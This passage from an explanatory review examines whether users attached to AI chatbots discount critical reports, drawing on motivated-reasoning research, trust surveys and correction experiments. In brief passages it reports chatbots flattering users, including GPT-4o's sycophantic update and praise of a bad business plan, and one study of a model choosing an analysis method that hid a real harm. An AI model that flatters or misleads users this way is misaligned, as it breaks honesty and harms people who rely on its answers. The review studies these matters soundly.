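| Sure that the assistant is safe, before the report | After a report with a ratio of 3 | After a report with a ratio of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
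| 50% | 25% | 45% |
| 90% | 75% | 88% |
| 99% | 97% | 98.8% |

Someone who starts out 99% sure of the assistant loses only 2 percentage points even if they trust the newspaper, while someone who starts at 50% loses 25. If attached users start out surer, their ratings could fall less than other people's even if they aren't biased.

But small changes should add up. After five independent reports with a ratio of 1.2, a user who began at 90% should be 78% sure, and after ten, 59%. A user who is still 88% sure after ten has not followed the rule, though they could fairly object that the reports were not independent, for example because ten newspapers had covered the same study.

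### What a user's own experience misses

The view that users are weighing the evidence reasonably is strongest when they can see for themselves how well the assistant performs, but often they cannot. Suppose someone has noticed ten mistakes in 500 answers, an error rate of 2%. If they catch only one mistake in ten, the assistant has made about 100, and the actual rate is about 20%. They may reason well from the mistakes they noticed and still trust the assistant far too much.

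Careful checking corrects this, but more use does not, because the user keeps missing the same share of errors. A user who checked 50 random answers against a reliable source would expect to find about ten errors if the higher error rate were correct and about one if the lower rate were. The translator has done something like this, but few people check a chatbot's advice on their health or their marriage so thoroughly.

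Personal experience is even weaker evidence about rare harms. Suppose an assistant causes serious harm in one conversation in 100,000. A user who has had 5,000 conversations has a 95% chance of having seen no harm. A perfectly safe assistant would always produce the same clean record, so that record is only about 1.05 times as likely with a safe assistant as with the harmful one. It should move someone who was 50% sure of the assistant's safety to 51%.

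Those 5,000 conversations would take about eight months at 20 a day. The user would need about 300,000 conversations, or 41 years at that rate, to have a 95% chance of experiencing the harm at least once. Yet if the public had 100 million conversations a day with the same assistant, the harm would occur about 1,000 times a day. A newspaper could easily find victims, while nearly every reader could truthfully say it had never happened to them.

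These figures assume that every conversation is equally risky. But a harm may mostly affect people in a mental health crisis, teenagers, or people who talk to the chatbot all night. In that case, an adult who uses it for spreadsheets learns almost nothing about the danger, even after years of use. Even if they are right that the assistant is safe for them, they may be wrong to conclude that the report is false.

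Flattery also distorts experience, because the user may remember a failure as a success. A person whose chatbot praised a bad business plan may count that conversation among the good ones.

### Whether anyone can tell motive from belief

Motivated reasoning and reasonable doubt can produce the same response to a report of an AI assistant's failure. Researchers have debated for decades how to tell them apart, mostly in studies of voters rather than AI users.

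Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, examined the common claim that Americans who doubt climate change reject the science because it is unwelcome. They found little clear evidence for this claim. Most of the data were equally consistent with people wanting accurate beliefs but disagreeing about which sources are credible.

Druckman and McGrath discuss an experiment in which a message about the scientific consensus on climate change persuaded Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not knowledgeable Republicans. The knowledgeable Republicans may have been protecting their beliefs, or they may have had little trust in climate scientists. Druckman and McGrath warn researchers against assuming that people are biased because they reject a source the researchers trust.

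Even people whose beliefs shift in the opposite direction from the evidence may be reasoning sensibly. If a listener thinks a speaker is knowledgeable but has opposing interests, it can make sense to do the opposite of what the speaker advises. Some GPT-4o users discounted OpenAI's warnings because they thought the company wanted to save money. That suspicion may have been mistaken, but it gave them a reason to doubt OpenAI that did not depend on fondness for the model.

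Druckman and McGrath say that motivated reasoning is hard to identify, not that it is rare. Their main test is whether a person's opinion on an issue affects how they rate new evidence about it. By this standard, a user can reasonably distrust a newspaper for its past mistakes, but not simply because its latest article contradicts their opinion of their chatbot.

Lilley and Wheaton (2024) point out that it may be rational to discard information that is far from what one already believes, because it seems less plausible. An adult whose bathroom scale reads nine kilograms should conclude that the scale is wrong. Likewise, the translator has good reason to suspect a study that finds half of the chatbot's sentences wrong. A user whose confidence comes from advertisements has much less reason to suspect it, even if they are just as confident.

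Lilley and Wheaton tested for bias by presenting information either as fact or as a hypothetical. People have less reason to resist a hypothetical, since it does not yet threaten anything they believe. According to the summary in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025), people changed their beliefs less when the information was real, particularly when it was unfavourable. A researcher could ask some chatbot users how they would react if a named university found a 5% rate of dangerous medical advice, and tell others that the university had found this. The source and the figure would have to be the same in both versions, or users might trust one more than the other.

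Little had already analysed the problem formally in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating* (2025). A person whose confidence comes from wanting to believe something responds to new evidence much like a person whose confidence comes from what they have learned. Little and Nunnari's test relies on the fact that, under Bayes' rule, the order in which people receive information should not affect their final beliefs, so researchers don't have to work out how much anyone should change their mind.

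In one experiment, Americans read reasons for and against real ballot propositions and learned which party's politicians tended to support each proposition. Some learned this before reading the reasons and others afterwards. If party loyalty distorted how people read the reasons, the endorsements should have had more effect when they came first, but they did not. Participants did rate reasons that matched their existing opinion as more persuasive. Researchers often take this pattern as a sign of bias, but people reasoning honestly from different beliefs could also produce it.

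In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the endorsements with a task, randomly assigning each participant to argue for or against a proposition. Among participants who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. The difference was nearly 12% among participants who knew their side from the start, apparently because having a case to make changed how they took in the information.

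If chatbot users behave similarly, someone who quietly reads a critical report may judge it fairly, while someone who is defending the chatbot on Reddit may not. The difference would come from arguing, even if both were equally attached to the chatbot. The posts researchers collect from public campaigns would then overstate how biased ordinary users are.

Another approach is to change people's motives directly. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, argues that a test can succeed only if it does this, and that earlier political experiments had not done it cleanly. Druckman and McGrath describe one attempt that used an American energy law. People supported the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did, but the endorsements did not affect those who expected to have to justify their position. The self-affirmation experiments on brands also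 changed people's motives, so they are better evidence of bias than a survey of loyal customers.

Strong evidence can change people's minds whatever their motives. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, used a British survey that was under way when a video emerged about Partygate, the scandal over social gatherings in government during Covid restrictions. Even supporters of the governing party rated the government's performance lower afterwards. Onishi argues that partisans are less likely to engage in motivated reasoning when the misconduct is severe and well documented and their party is clearly responsible. Reports about chatbots often don't meet these conditions, and the undecided lawsuits over GPT-4o, for example, did not.

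A user's education does not show whether they are biased either. *Bayesian or biased?* found that people who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up with political beliefs closer to those that unbiased updating would have produced. Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, found that cognitive ability helped people accept facts that contradicted their positions, but increased motivated reasoning on some topics. More complex topics seemed to produce more motivated reasoning. Chatbot safety is a complex topic, so a well-informed user's objections to a report could be expert criticism or skilful excuses.

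### Reversing a study's conclusion

A common test for motivated reasoning is to describe the same study to two groups and change only its conclusion. For example, both groups could read that researchers asked a chatbot 200 medical questions and had doctors grade the answers, but one group would read that the chatbot did well and the other that it did badly. The method is the same in both versions, so if users call it sound when the chatbot does well and flawed when it does badly, they appear to be judging the study by whether they like the result.

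Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, call this design "outcome switching" and argue that it often fails to isolate motive. Switching the conclusion also changes other things that affect people's reasoning, such as how surprising the result is to the reader.

A calculation shows how large the problem can be. Suppose a user with no feelings about a chatbot is 90% sure it is safe and believes that 80% of such studies are sound. Assume for simplicity that a sound study always reaches the right answer and a poor one is right half the time. By Bayes' rule, the user should be 88% sure that the study was sound if it finds the chatbot safe, but 44% sure if it finds the chatbot unsafe.

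A researcher who asked only about the study's quality would think this user badly biased. Yet even though the user doubts the study, its unfavourable result should lower their confidence that the chatbot is safe from 90% to 50%. Researchers should therefore measure changes in beliefs about the chatbot as well as opinions of the study.

Researchers could also vary the order, with half of the participants rating the method before they learn the result and half after. Everyone would finish with the same information, so if the order changed their final opinion of the chatbot, surprise at the result would be a poor explanation.

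*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) varied both the direction of a result and the label attached to it. AI models analysed invented medical records to see whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Yang told the models that the exposure was either alcohol, which they already considered a likely cause, or a Covid vaccine, which they considered an unlikely one. The numbers were identical under both labels. Because the subjects were AI models, the findings are not direct evidence about human users, but the design could be adapted for people.

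One tempting way of analysing the records gave the wrong answer in both sets of data. In the first set, it hid a real harm, and the model GLM-5.2 chose it in 72% of the vaccine runs and 40% of the alcohol runs. In the second set, it made a harm appear where there was none, and the model chose it in none of the vaccine runs and 20% of the alcohol runs.

Different beliefs about vaccines and alcohol might justify different methods, but then the preference should have stayed the same in both sets of data. Instead, it reversed when the method's answer did. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the faulty method. Yang considered the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive.

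### An experiment on people who like and dislike AI

Hemesath and Tepe (2025) report the closest human experiment on AI in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*. They asked 1,692 German adults to judge how well AI handled parking permit applications, and another 2,464 to judge self-driving cars and predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend. Participants first answered questions about their attitudes to AI, then saw a small table of results and chose which of two options had performed better.

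The parking table was easy to misread because the office with more satisfied applicants had the lower satisfaction rate. One office had 348 satisfied applicants and 98 dissatisfied ones (78% satisfied), while the other had 202 and 41 (83%). The researchers told some participants that one set of results came from clerks and the other from AI, and swapped the labels for half of them so that each did better in half the cases. The remaining participants saw neutral labels such as "Municipality A".

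When the labels were neutral, participants' attitudes to AI did not affect their answers. With the real labels, participants whose attitudes strongly favoured the right answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose it than those who saw neutral labels, and participants whose attitudes strongly opposed it were more than 20 points less likely. The pattern was similar when the topic was self-driving cars. When the topic was prisoners, attitudes mattered only if the right answer was unwelcome.

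This is fairly good evidence that feelings about AI affect how people read evidence about it. A surprising result could justify doubting a study, but it does not change which office has the higher share in the table.

Even so, some participants may have been guessing. Only 52% chose the right answer in the parking case, barely more than chance. People who could not work out the percentages may have guessed based on what they already believed about AI, which is sensible. Hemesath and Tepe also acknowledge that giving the table less weight would be less irrational if people treated it as one uncertain piece of evidence.

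The experiment measured attitudes to AI in general, and participants had not chosen or talked to the systems involved. Nobody appears to have run a similar test comparing regular users of a chatbot with non-users, so it is unclear whether using an assistant makes people more biased, better informed or both.

### Bias among critics of AI

Hemesath and Tepe combined people who liked AI with people who disliked it, so their main results do not show which group was more biased. But the same test can identify a critic who praises a study when a chatbot fails and criticizes it when the chatbot passes.

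Critics can have motives of their own. An illustrator who is losing work to image generators may want to hear that the tools are useless, and a journalist who has spent a year on a story about chatbot harms has a reputation to protect. Criticism can also be part of a person's identity. In *Why smart people make weak arguments*, May suggests that opposing AI has become a way to signal moral seriousness in polarised circles, though May does not measure this. May also accepts that it is natural, and probably rational, to adopt criticisms that one's friends and respected experts endorse.

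Experience can mislead critics too. Suppose a teacher recognises AI-written essays only when they are clumsy. The good ones pass as students' own work, so the teacher concludes that AI writes badly. The teacher overlooks successes much as the user with 500 answers overlooked errors, and can reach the wrong conclusion without any motive for doing so.

A fair experiment would therefore recruit heavy users, non-users and outspoken critics, measure how safe each person already thought the chatbot was, and randomly assign them to read a favourable or unfavourable version of the same study. If users and critics with equally strong opinions rated the unwelcome version lower by the same amount, loyalty to an assistant would not be needed to explain the result. If users lowered their ratings more, attachment would be a more plausible explanation, especially if the effect was larger among more attached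 users.

Researchers can also favour the answers they expect. Druckman and McGrath admit that they might have looked for ambiguous evidence because it suited their argument. Someone who studies attachment to chatbots could make the opposite mistake by attributing a user's well-founded objection to a report of a chatbot's failure to that attachment.

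## What surveys and long-term studies show about use, trust and attachment

People who use chatbots tend to trust them more than people who don't, but attachment may not be the reason. Some people start using a chatbot because they already trust it, and some stop when they lose trust in it. Studies lasting several weeks have found that attachment can grow quickly, but they have not found that it makes people more confident in the chatbot or more willing to recommend it.

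### Trust among users and non-users

According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users and 20% of everyone surveyed. The underlying survey covered almost 100,000 people online in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. The "users" are probably the 10% who got news from a chatbot each week, because a group that size would produce the overall figure of 20%.

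Even among people who used chatbots for news, fewer than half said they trusted the news they got, and many checked it. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source. People who clicked through from a chatbot were more likely to be verifying the news than people who clicked through from a search engine or social media.

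In other areas of life, people also use AI without trusting it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. It found that 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, so at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it. The questions covered AI systems in general, not just chatbots.

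In February 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). About half used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily, including 4% who used them almost constantly. The age groups that used chatbots most were also the most pessimistic about AI's effects over the next 20 years.

| Age | Use chatbots | Expect AI to be bad for society | Expect AI to be bad for them personally |
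|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 37% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 30% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 28% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 28% |

Grouping the same people by ethnicity gives the opposite impression. Asian Americans used chatbots the most (70%), and they were the only group in which more people expected AI to be good for them than expected it to be bad (41% versus 20%). Neither comparison shows how one person's opinion changes with use. Worrying about AI is also different from distrusting an assistant. A young illustrator might rely on ChatGPT's answers every day and still fear that AI will take their job.

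### Errors that users meet

For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. The companies have since released newer models, so the rates may have changed.

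Trained journalists would have noticed problems that many readers miss. BBC research found that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, trusted AI to summarise accurately, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*.

People who notice an AI assistant's error may blame someone else for it. In the BBC's *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News*, 35% of British adults agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. A reader who finds that a chatbot has misquoted a newspaper might lose trust in the newspaper but not in the chatbot. This could happen without any attachment to the chatbot, because the reader may not know how the error arose.

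The New Times reports that 56% of people in the Melbourne and KPMG survey were making mistakes in their work because of AI, and that 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. Those percentages do not show what people did after a mistake. An accountant who found an error in an AI-written report might keep the tool and check the figures next time, or might give it up and so be missing from a later survey of users.

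### Four explanations for the link between use and trust

People who already trust chatbots may be more likely to use them. The Reuters Institute leans towards this explanation because getting news from a chatbot is still a deliberate choice, whereas people often come across news on social media while doing something else. The explanation also fits Gottfried and colleagues' finding that most Americans who did not use chatbots gave possible inaccuracy as a reason.

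People may carry the same attitude from one chatbot to another. For *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of AI companions and had 110 of them talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. How participants saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw the new chatbot, and their views of the two began to converge in the third week. This suggests that people bring a disposition to a new chatbot, although their earlier experience with companions may have helped form it.

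Another possibility is that use builds trust, because people see a long run of apparently good answers. To show this, researchers need to measure trust before people start using the chatbot, but most surveys measure it only once.

Users may also learn which tasks suit the tool. A shopkeeper might find that a chatbot writes good letters but adds up badly, and then use it only for letters. If a survey asked whether they trusted the chatbot, the shopkeeper would probably think of the letters and say yes. A non-user might think of a news story about false medical advice and say no, and both answers could be reasonable.

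*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025), a survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots, gives some hint of such learning. Curiosity about the technology drew 31% of them to the chatbot, but only 21% gave it as a reason for continuing. Practical help mattered more as a reason to continue than as a reason to start. Only 12% first came for companionship, and 10% stayed for it.

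However, everyone in that survey had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. The survey therefore missed people who tried one and disliked it, and their absence alone can make experienced users look more trusting. Suppose 1,000 people start using an assistant. Half trust it at 8 out of 10 and half at 4 out of 10, and their trust never changes. Every six months, 10% of the more trusting users and 60% of the less trusting ones stop using it.

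| Time since starting | Users with trust of 8 | Users with trust of 4 | Average trust of remaining users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 6.0 |
| Six months | 450 | 200 | 6.8 |
| One year | 405 | 80 | 7.3 |

In a survey after a year, long-standing users would report more trust in the assistant than newcomers (7.3 against 6.0). The 515 people who had left would average 4.7, far below current users. These differences could appear without anyone being attached to the assistant, and even though using it had not raised anyone's trust.

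Departures can also hide the effect of a critical report. If 200 of the less trusting newcomers quit after reading the report, the average among the remaining 800 users would be 6.5, up from 6.0 among the original 1,000. A researcher who surveyed only current users might conclude that the report had made people more loyal, even though it had led a fifth of them to leave.

All four explanations could be partly true. To tell them apart, researchers would have to follow the same people from before their first conversation with an assistant, keep surveying those who quit, and ask how much people trust the assistant with particular tasks.

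### How common strong attachment is on ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in late 2024, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab looked for emotional use of ChatGPT. They compared "power users" of Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for spoken conversation, with randomly chosen users of the same feature. Each power user had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

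A pop-up survey in ChatGPT received answers from 1,743 power users and 2,333 other users. The power users agreed slightly less than the others that they could rely on ChatGPT for useful or knowledge-seeking tasks. They were slightly more likely to consider it a friend and to expect to be upset if its personality changed, but only a minority of either group considered it a friend.

In this survey, heavier users were a little more attached to ChatGPT but no more confident that it was useful. Manoli and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared Replika and ChatGPT users. The pop-up survey is limited because people chose whether to answer, and users who had lost patience with ChatGPT may have closed the pop-up or already stopped using ChatGPT.

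Phang and colleagues also used software to look for emotional signs, such as affectionate language or requests for comfort, in the conversations of about 6,000 power users. Most users showed most of these signs rarely. The top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

The software's results matched what people reported about themselves. Among roughly 400 users for whom both were available, those who called ChatGPT a friend expressed affection and sought support more often. An emotional conversation doesn't prove attachment, however, since someone might ask for comfort after a bereavement and never miss the chatbot later.

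The researchers also tracked how power users changed over time. Among those with at least 14 days of use, the emotional signs in their conversations mostly stayed level or became less frequent, though a small group showed more of them. The tracking began only after people had become heavy users, so it could have missed earlier changes.

ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so if one in a thousand were strongly attached, that would be more than 400,000 people. The number of signatures on the petition to keep GPT-4o was about 0.006% of 400 million, so the signers could easily all be unusually attached users.

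Several of the survey's 11 questions were about attachment, such as whether people would be upset to lose access to ChatGPT, but none were about whether they had heard of critical reports or other evidence against it, or what they thought of that evidence.

### A four-week trial with GPT-4o

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a randomised trial by the same researchers. Before the sycophantic update of April 2025, 981 people used GPT-4o for 28 days and were told to talk to it for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice.

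The trial measured emotional dependence, meaning distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. This overlaps with attachment but also covers unhealthy reliance. After the first week, the average score was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day were more dependent at the end, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier scores. Participants who trusted it more were also more dependent at the end.

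Neither link shows what caused the dependence. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and those with less social contact at the start tended to talk slightly longer. Loneliness might have led people both to talk more and to become more dependent. The researchers measured trust only at the end, so trust in the chatbot may have led to dependence or resulted from it.

The random assignment gives better evidence about the chatbot's manner. People with the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 minutes for those using text. After accounting for time spent, however, people with the expressive voice were less dependent than those using text, so time alone did not determine dependence. The advantage of the voice versions faded among people who used them for longer each day.

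The study had no group that went without a chatbot. Phang and colleagues report that 2,539 people joined the trial, so only 39% completed it. The study offered participants $100 for finishing, but some who disliked the chatbot may still have dropped out, which would have left a group more favourable to it than the one that started.

### Five weeks of assigned emotional use

Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, tested what happens when people start using a chatbot for emotional support. They assigned 89 people to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi and asked them to spend at least 10 minutes a day discussing personal problems, stress or health, or trying to make friends with the chatbot. Another 60 people used the internet and AI as usual. The table shows how much each group's average ratings changed over five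 weeks.

| What participants rated | Assigned emotional use | Usual use |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment to the AI | +61% | +28% |
| The AI's empathy | +35% | +9% |
| Satisfaction with the AI | +18% | +7% |
| The AI's helpfulness | +15% | +7% |
| Willingness to recommend AI | +19% | +22% |
| Dependence on AI | +9% | +10% |

Attachment, perceived empathy and satisfaction rose significantly more with assigned use, but helpfulness, willingness to recommend and dependence did not. Recommending an assistant is one sign of loyalty, so this is some evidence that people can grow attached without becoming much more loyal. But the study was too small to rule out a modest effect, and nobody gave participants a reason to reconsider the chatbot, such as a critical report.

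The groups were also not fully comparable. People with an assigned chatbot rated that product, while the others rated AI in general. The assigned group also started with lower satisfaction and helpfulness ratings, so those ratings had more room to rise.

At the end of the study, 36 of the 89 people with an assigned chatbot agreed that they felt attached to it. One wrote of ChatGPT, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night." But when asked whether they had developed an emotional attachment, the group averaged 2.21 out of 5, below the midpoint. Some people evidently took "attached", a word whose meaning is widely disputed, to mean something weaker than emotional attachment.

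The figure of 36 in 89 also cannot be applied to chatbot users in general, because the researchers asked these people to have emotional conversations, deliberately recruited lonely people, and lost about a quarter of the participants before the end. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, only one in ten American adults used chatbots for emotional support, though one in five of those under 30 did.

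The trial by Kirk and colleagues is the more direct test of whether a bond raises confidence. People in it missed the warmer versions of an AI more but rated them no more helpful. Both studies lasted about a month, so a bond that develops over years might have a different effect.

### What cancellations can show

If attachment makes users resist evidence, attached users should be less likely than others to leave after a serious critical report. Total cancellations cannot test this because they do not separate attached users from others. If 5% of subscribers cancel in an ordinary month and 8% cancel in the month after the report, the report may have driven away the additional 3%, but all of them could have been people who hardly used the product. The increase would be evidence against loyalty only if attached users left at a similar rate to others, and did so because of the report.

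Some people cancel out of loyalty. The Reddit user who threatened to cancel over GPT-4o was devoted to the model, and many Replika users who asked for refunds were angry about the change to their companions. Counting departures as disloyalty would misclassify some of the chatbot's strongest defenders. People who love a brand can also turn against it, so an angry departure does not show that someone was never attached.

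Staying with an AI assistant doesn't necessarily show loyalty or trust. An employee may keep using a chatbot because their company pays for it, and a free user who has lost faith in it may never bother to close the account.

OpenAI may already have the data for a better test. Phang and colleagues linked survey answers from November 2024 to users' accounts. Five months after the survey, the company admitted that an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic. With users' consent, researchers could check whether people who had called ChatGPT a friend reduced their use less after that admission than other users who had talked to it equally often. They would also need to ask which users had heard about the admission, since the others could not have been resisting it.

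## Whether attached users accept corrections

A correction is easier to study than a critical report because it concerns one statement and has a right answer. Researchers can ask people how strongly they believe something false a chatbot told them, correct it, and ask again. If attachment makes users resist evidence in general, more attached users should change their beliefs less after the correction. The most direct experiment so far found no sign of this, though its participants had known the chatbot for only a few minutes.

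### A health myth from a friendly chatbot

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant talked for about 15 minutes to Drew, a chatbot they introduced as friendly and keen to get to know people. Drew asked, for example, whether the participant had a favourite dish, and claimed to like Italian food.

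The conversation then turned to health, and Drew stated a common myth, such as the claim that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who have trouble falling asleep should stay in bed. Participants rated how much they believed the myth on a seven-point scale. They also rated a true statement on the same topic, which was included to avoid suspicion. After more small talk, they received a correction and rated their belief in the myth again.

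The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. One group read the correction on a webpage, another heard it from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and the third heard it from Drew. The chatbots asked people why they believed the myth, presented evidence against it and invited them to reflect. Afterwards, everyone rated Drew on seven-point scales.

| Source of the correction | Fall in belief (points) | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Correlation between self-disclosure and fall in belief |
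|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 | −0.02 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 | −0.12 |
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 | 0.38 |

Participants gave up the myth about as readily whichever source corrected it. The differences in belief were not significant, but the groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest difference. The results are consistent with Drew being almost a point more effective than the webpage, or about half a point less effective.

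The source mattered more for what people thought of Drew. Those who heard the correction from Drew rated Drew about 0.8 points more trustworthy than the other groups did. Some people in the other groups held Drew's charm against it. One who had read the webpage wrote that Drew "seemed credible at the time but that was probably because he was so pleasant." Another, who had talked to Dr. Kerry, suspected Drew of being "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie to me". But a participant whom Drew had corrected thought Drew's willingness to check its own statements made it "appear more honest".

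### How the bond affected the corrections

Participants also reported how much they had told Drew about themselves. The last column of the table shows the correlation between this self-disclosure and changing one's mind, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. People who had disclosed more gave up the myth more fully when Drew corrected it, but disclosure made almost no difference when the correction came from a webpage or Dr. Kerry.

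If the simplest version of the friendship view is right, the people closest to Drew should have been more resistant to an outsider who contradicted Drew. The experiment did not detect this, but only about 33 people in Dr. Kerry's group entered the analysis. A true correlation anywhere between about −0.44 and 0.24 would fit the result, so closeness could still have made people moderately more resistant to Dr. Kerry.

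The apparent benefit of closeness when Drew corrected itself is uncertain too. The correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in how far people changed their minds. It was significantly stronger than the correlation in Dr. Kerry's group, but not significantly stronger than the one in the webpage group. Sen and Lee also report that four measures of the relationship together explained 82.5% of the variation. That looks too high, and the accompanying statistics suggest that they left a constant term out of the calculation, which inflates such figures.

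In all three groups, people who had believed the myth more strongly at first changed their minds more, because their belief had more room to decrease. If the people who confided in Drew had also believed it more strongly at first, this could explain part of the link between confiding and changing their minds. But the link should then have appeared in the other groups as well.

The average fall in belief was similar in every group, so if the link is real, people who had told Drew little about themselves probably changed their minds less when Drew corrected itself than when an outsider did. One such participant reported "the same feelings towards Drew as I have toward my pencil eraser", and Sen and Lee thought this person treated the correction as a bare claim. They believe people who felt connected to Drew thought harder about its explanation. This is plausible, but they inferred it from participants'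 comments and did not measure how carefully anyone thought.

### From fifteen minutes to a long relationship

Drew was equally friendly to everyone, and participants decided for themselves how much to disclose. Agreeable people may both confide more in a chatbot and accept more of what it tells them, in which case the bond itself would have no effect. Sen and Lee also had few unattached people for comparison, since average liking for Drew was above 6 out of 7 in every group.

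Sen and Lee concluded that self-correction protected Drew's reputation. But they measured trust only after the correction, and every participant had heard a false statement, so the study can't show how much people would have trusted Drew if Drew had made no mistakes. Self-correction may have left trust unchanged, raised it, or lowered it less than outside correction did. Judging by the test statistics, Sen and Lee also appear to have analysed only about 102 of the 120 people they recruited. If the others tended to dislike Drew or reject the correction, the remaining participants would look more persuadable than the full group.

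A mistake about spinach also gives people little reason to think worse of Drew, while a report that Drew endangers teenagers would give them a strong reason. Sen and Lee cite research on trust between people that separates failures of competence from failures of integrity. Finding and fixing a mistake is a good way to answer doubts about competence, but it would do little to answer a charge that a chatbot flatters people to keep them talking.

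A stronger experiment would use random assignment to create attachment, as Kirk and colleagues did by giving participants warmer or colder versions of an AI for a month. They found that emotional conversations also deepened attachment, so the experiment could vary the topic too. At the end, either the AI or an outside source could correct false advice that participants had acted on, while another group would receive no false advice.

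### Humanlike advisers and trust after errors

Well before Drew, researchers were studying whether a humanlike manner protects trust. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) describes three experiments in which people took advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more humanlike advisers held up better, particularly when there was more uncertainty. The paper calls this trust resilience. More accurate advice does not explain the difference, because the advice got worse whoever gave it.

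The differences between the advisers largely disappeared when they also tried to repair trust as a person might. A plain computer may therefore gain much of the same protection by responding well to its errors.

Later research has not clearly confirmed the original effect. In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) asked 60 people to guess the meanings of 96 foreign words, with recommendations from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The reliability of the recommendations fell from 100% to zero. Trust declined differently for each adviser, but Hapsari and colleagues found little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient.

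Rapport can even make errors more damaging. In *Culture, Errors, and Rapport-Building Dialogue in Social Agents* (2018), American participants seemed to react worse to an agent's errors if it had made friendly conversation first, while Japanese participants, if anything, reacted less badly. The researchers suspected that the conversation had prolonged the agent's run of good performance, making its errors more jarring to the Americans. The difference between the two cultures was only marginally significant.

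These results may be mixed partly because closeness and trust depend on different things. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) analysed more than 2,000 interactions between 115 people and language models. When a model seemed to share people's emotions, they felt closer and more similar to it, but they did not trust it more. Warmth raised trust, but nearly all of the gain came from moving beyond a low level of warmth. Users might therefore be no more likely to reject evidence of a very affectionate companion's failures than evidence of a moderately polite assistant's.

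An error can also make a chatbot seem more human and more likable, even to a user who fully accepts the correction. Sen and Lee cite an experiment in which people found agents that corrected their own mistakes more humanlike and capable than agents that made none. One of Sen and Lee's own participants wrote that a little misinformation "makes the bot feel more real".

### What people want from a chatbot's apology

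The wording of a chatbot's apology may affect what users learn from its mistake. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a fictional user, Alice, noticed it. The chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to Alice because she was a woman, invented a citation, or gave a confusing time for a booking.

Participants repeatedly chose between two apologies, each of which was rote, explanatory or empathic. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry". An explanatory one added the cause, such as biases in the training data, and an empathic one acknowledged the effect on Alice.

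Participants generally preferred apologies that explained the mistake. After the biased career advice, however, they preferred empathetic apologies, and some thought the explanation made excuses for the chatbot. They had no clear preference after the invented citation. They said they would trust the chatbot's next answer more after the booking error than after the biased advice or the invented citation.

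Participants who enjoyed small talk with chatbots were more likely to choose the empathic apology. Enjoyment of small talk was the closest thing to attachment that the experiment measured, though the two are different. If attached users have the same preference, they may favour the apology from which they learn least. A user can learn to look up the next citation from an explanation that the chatbot does not check its sources, but not from sympathy for wasted time.

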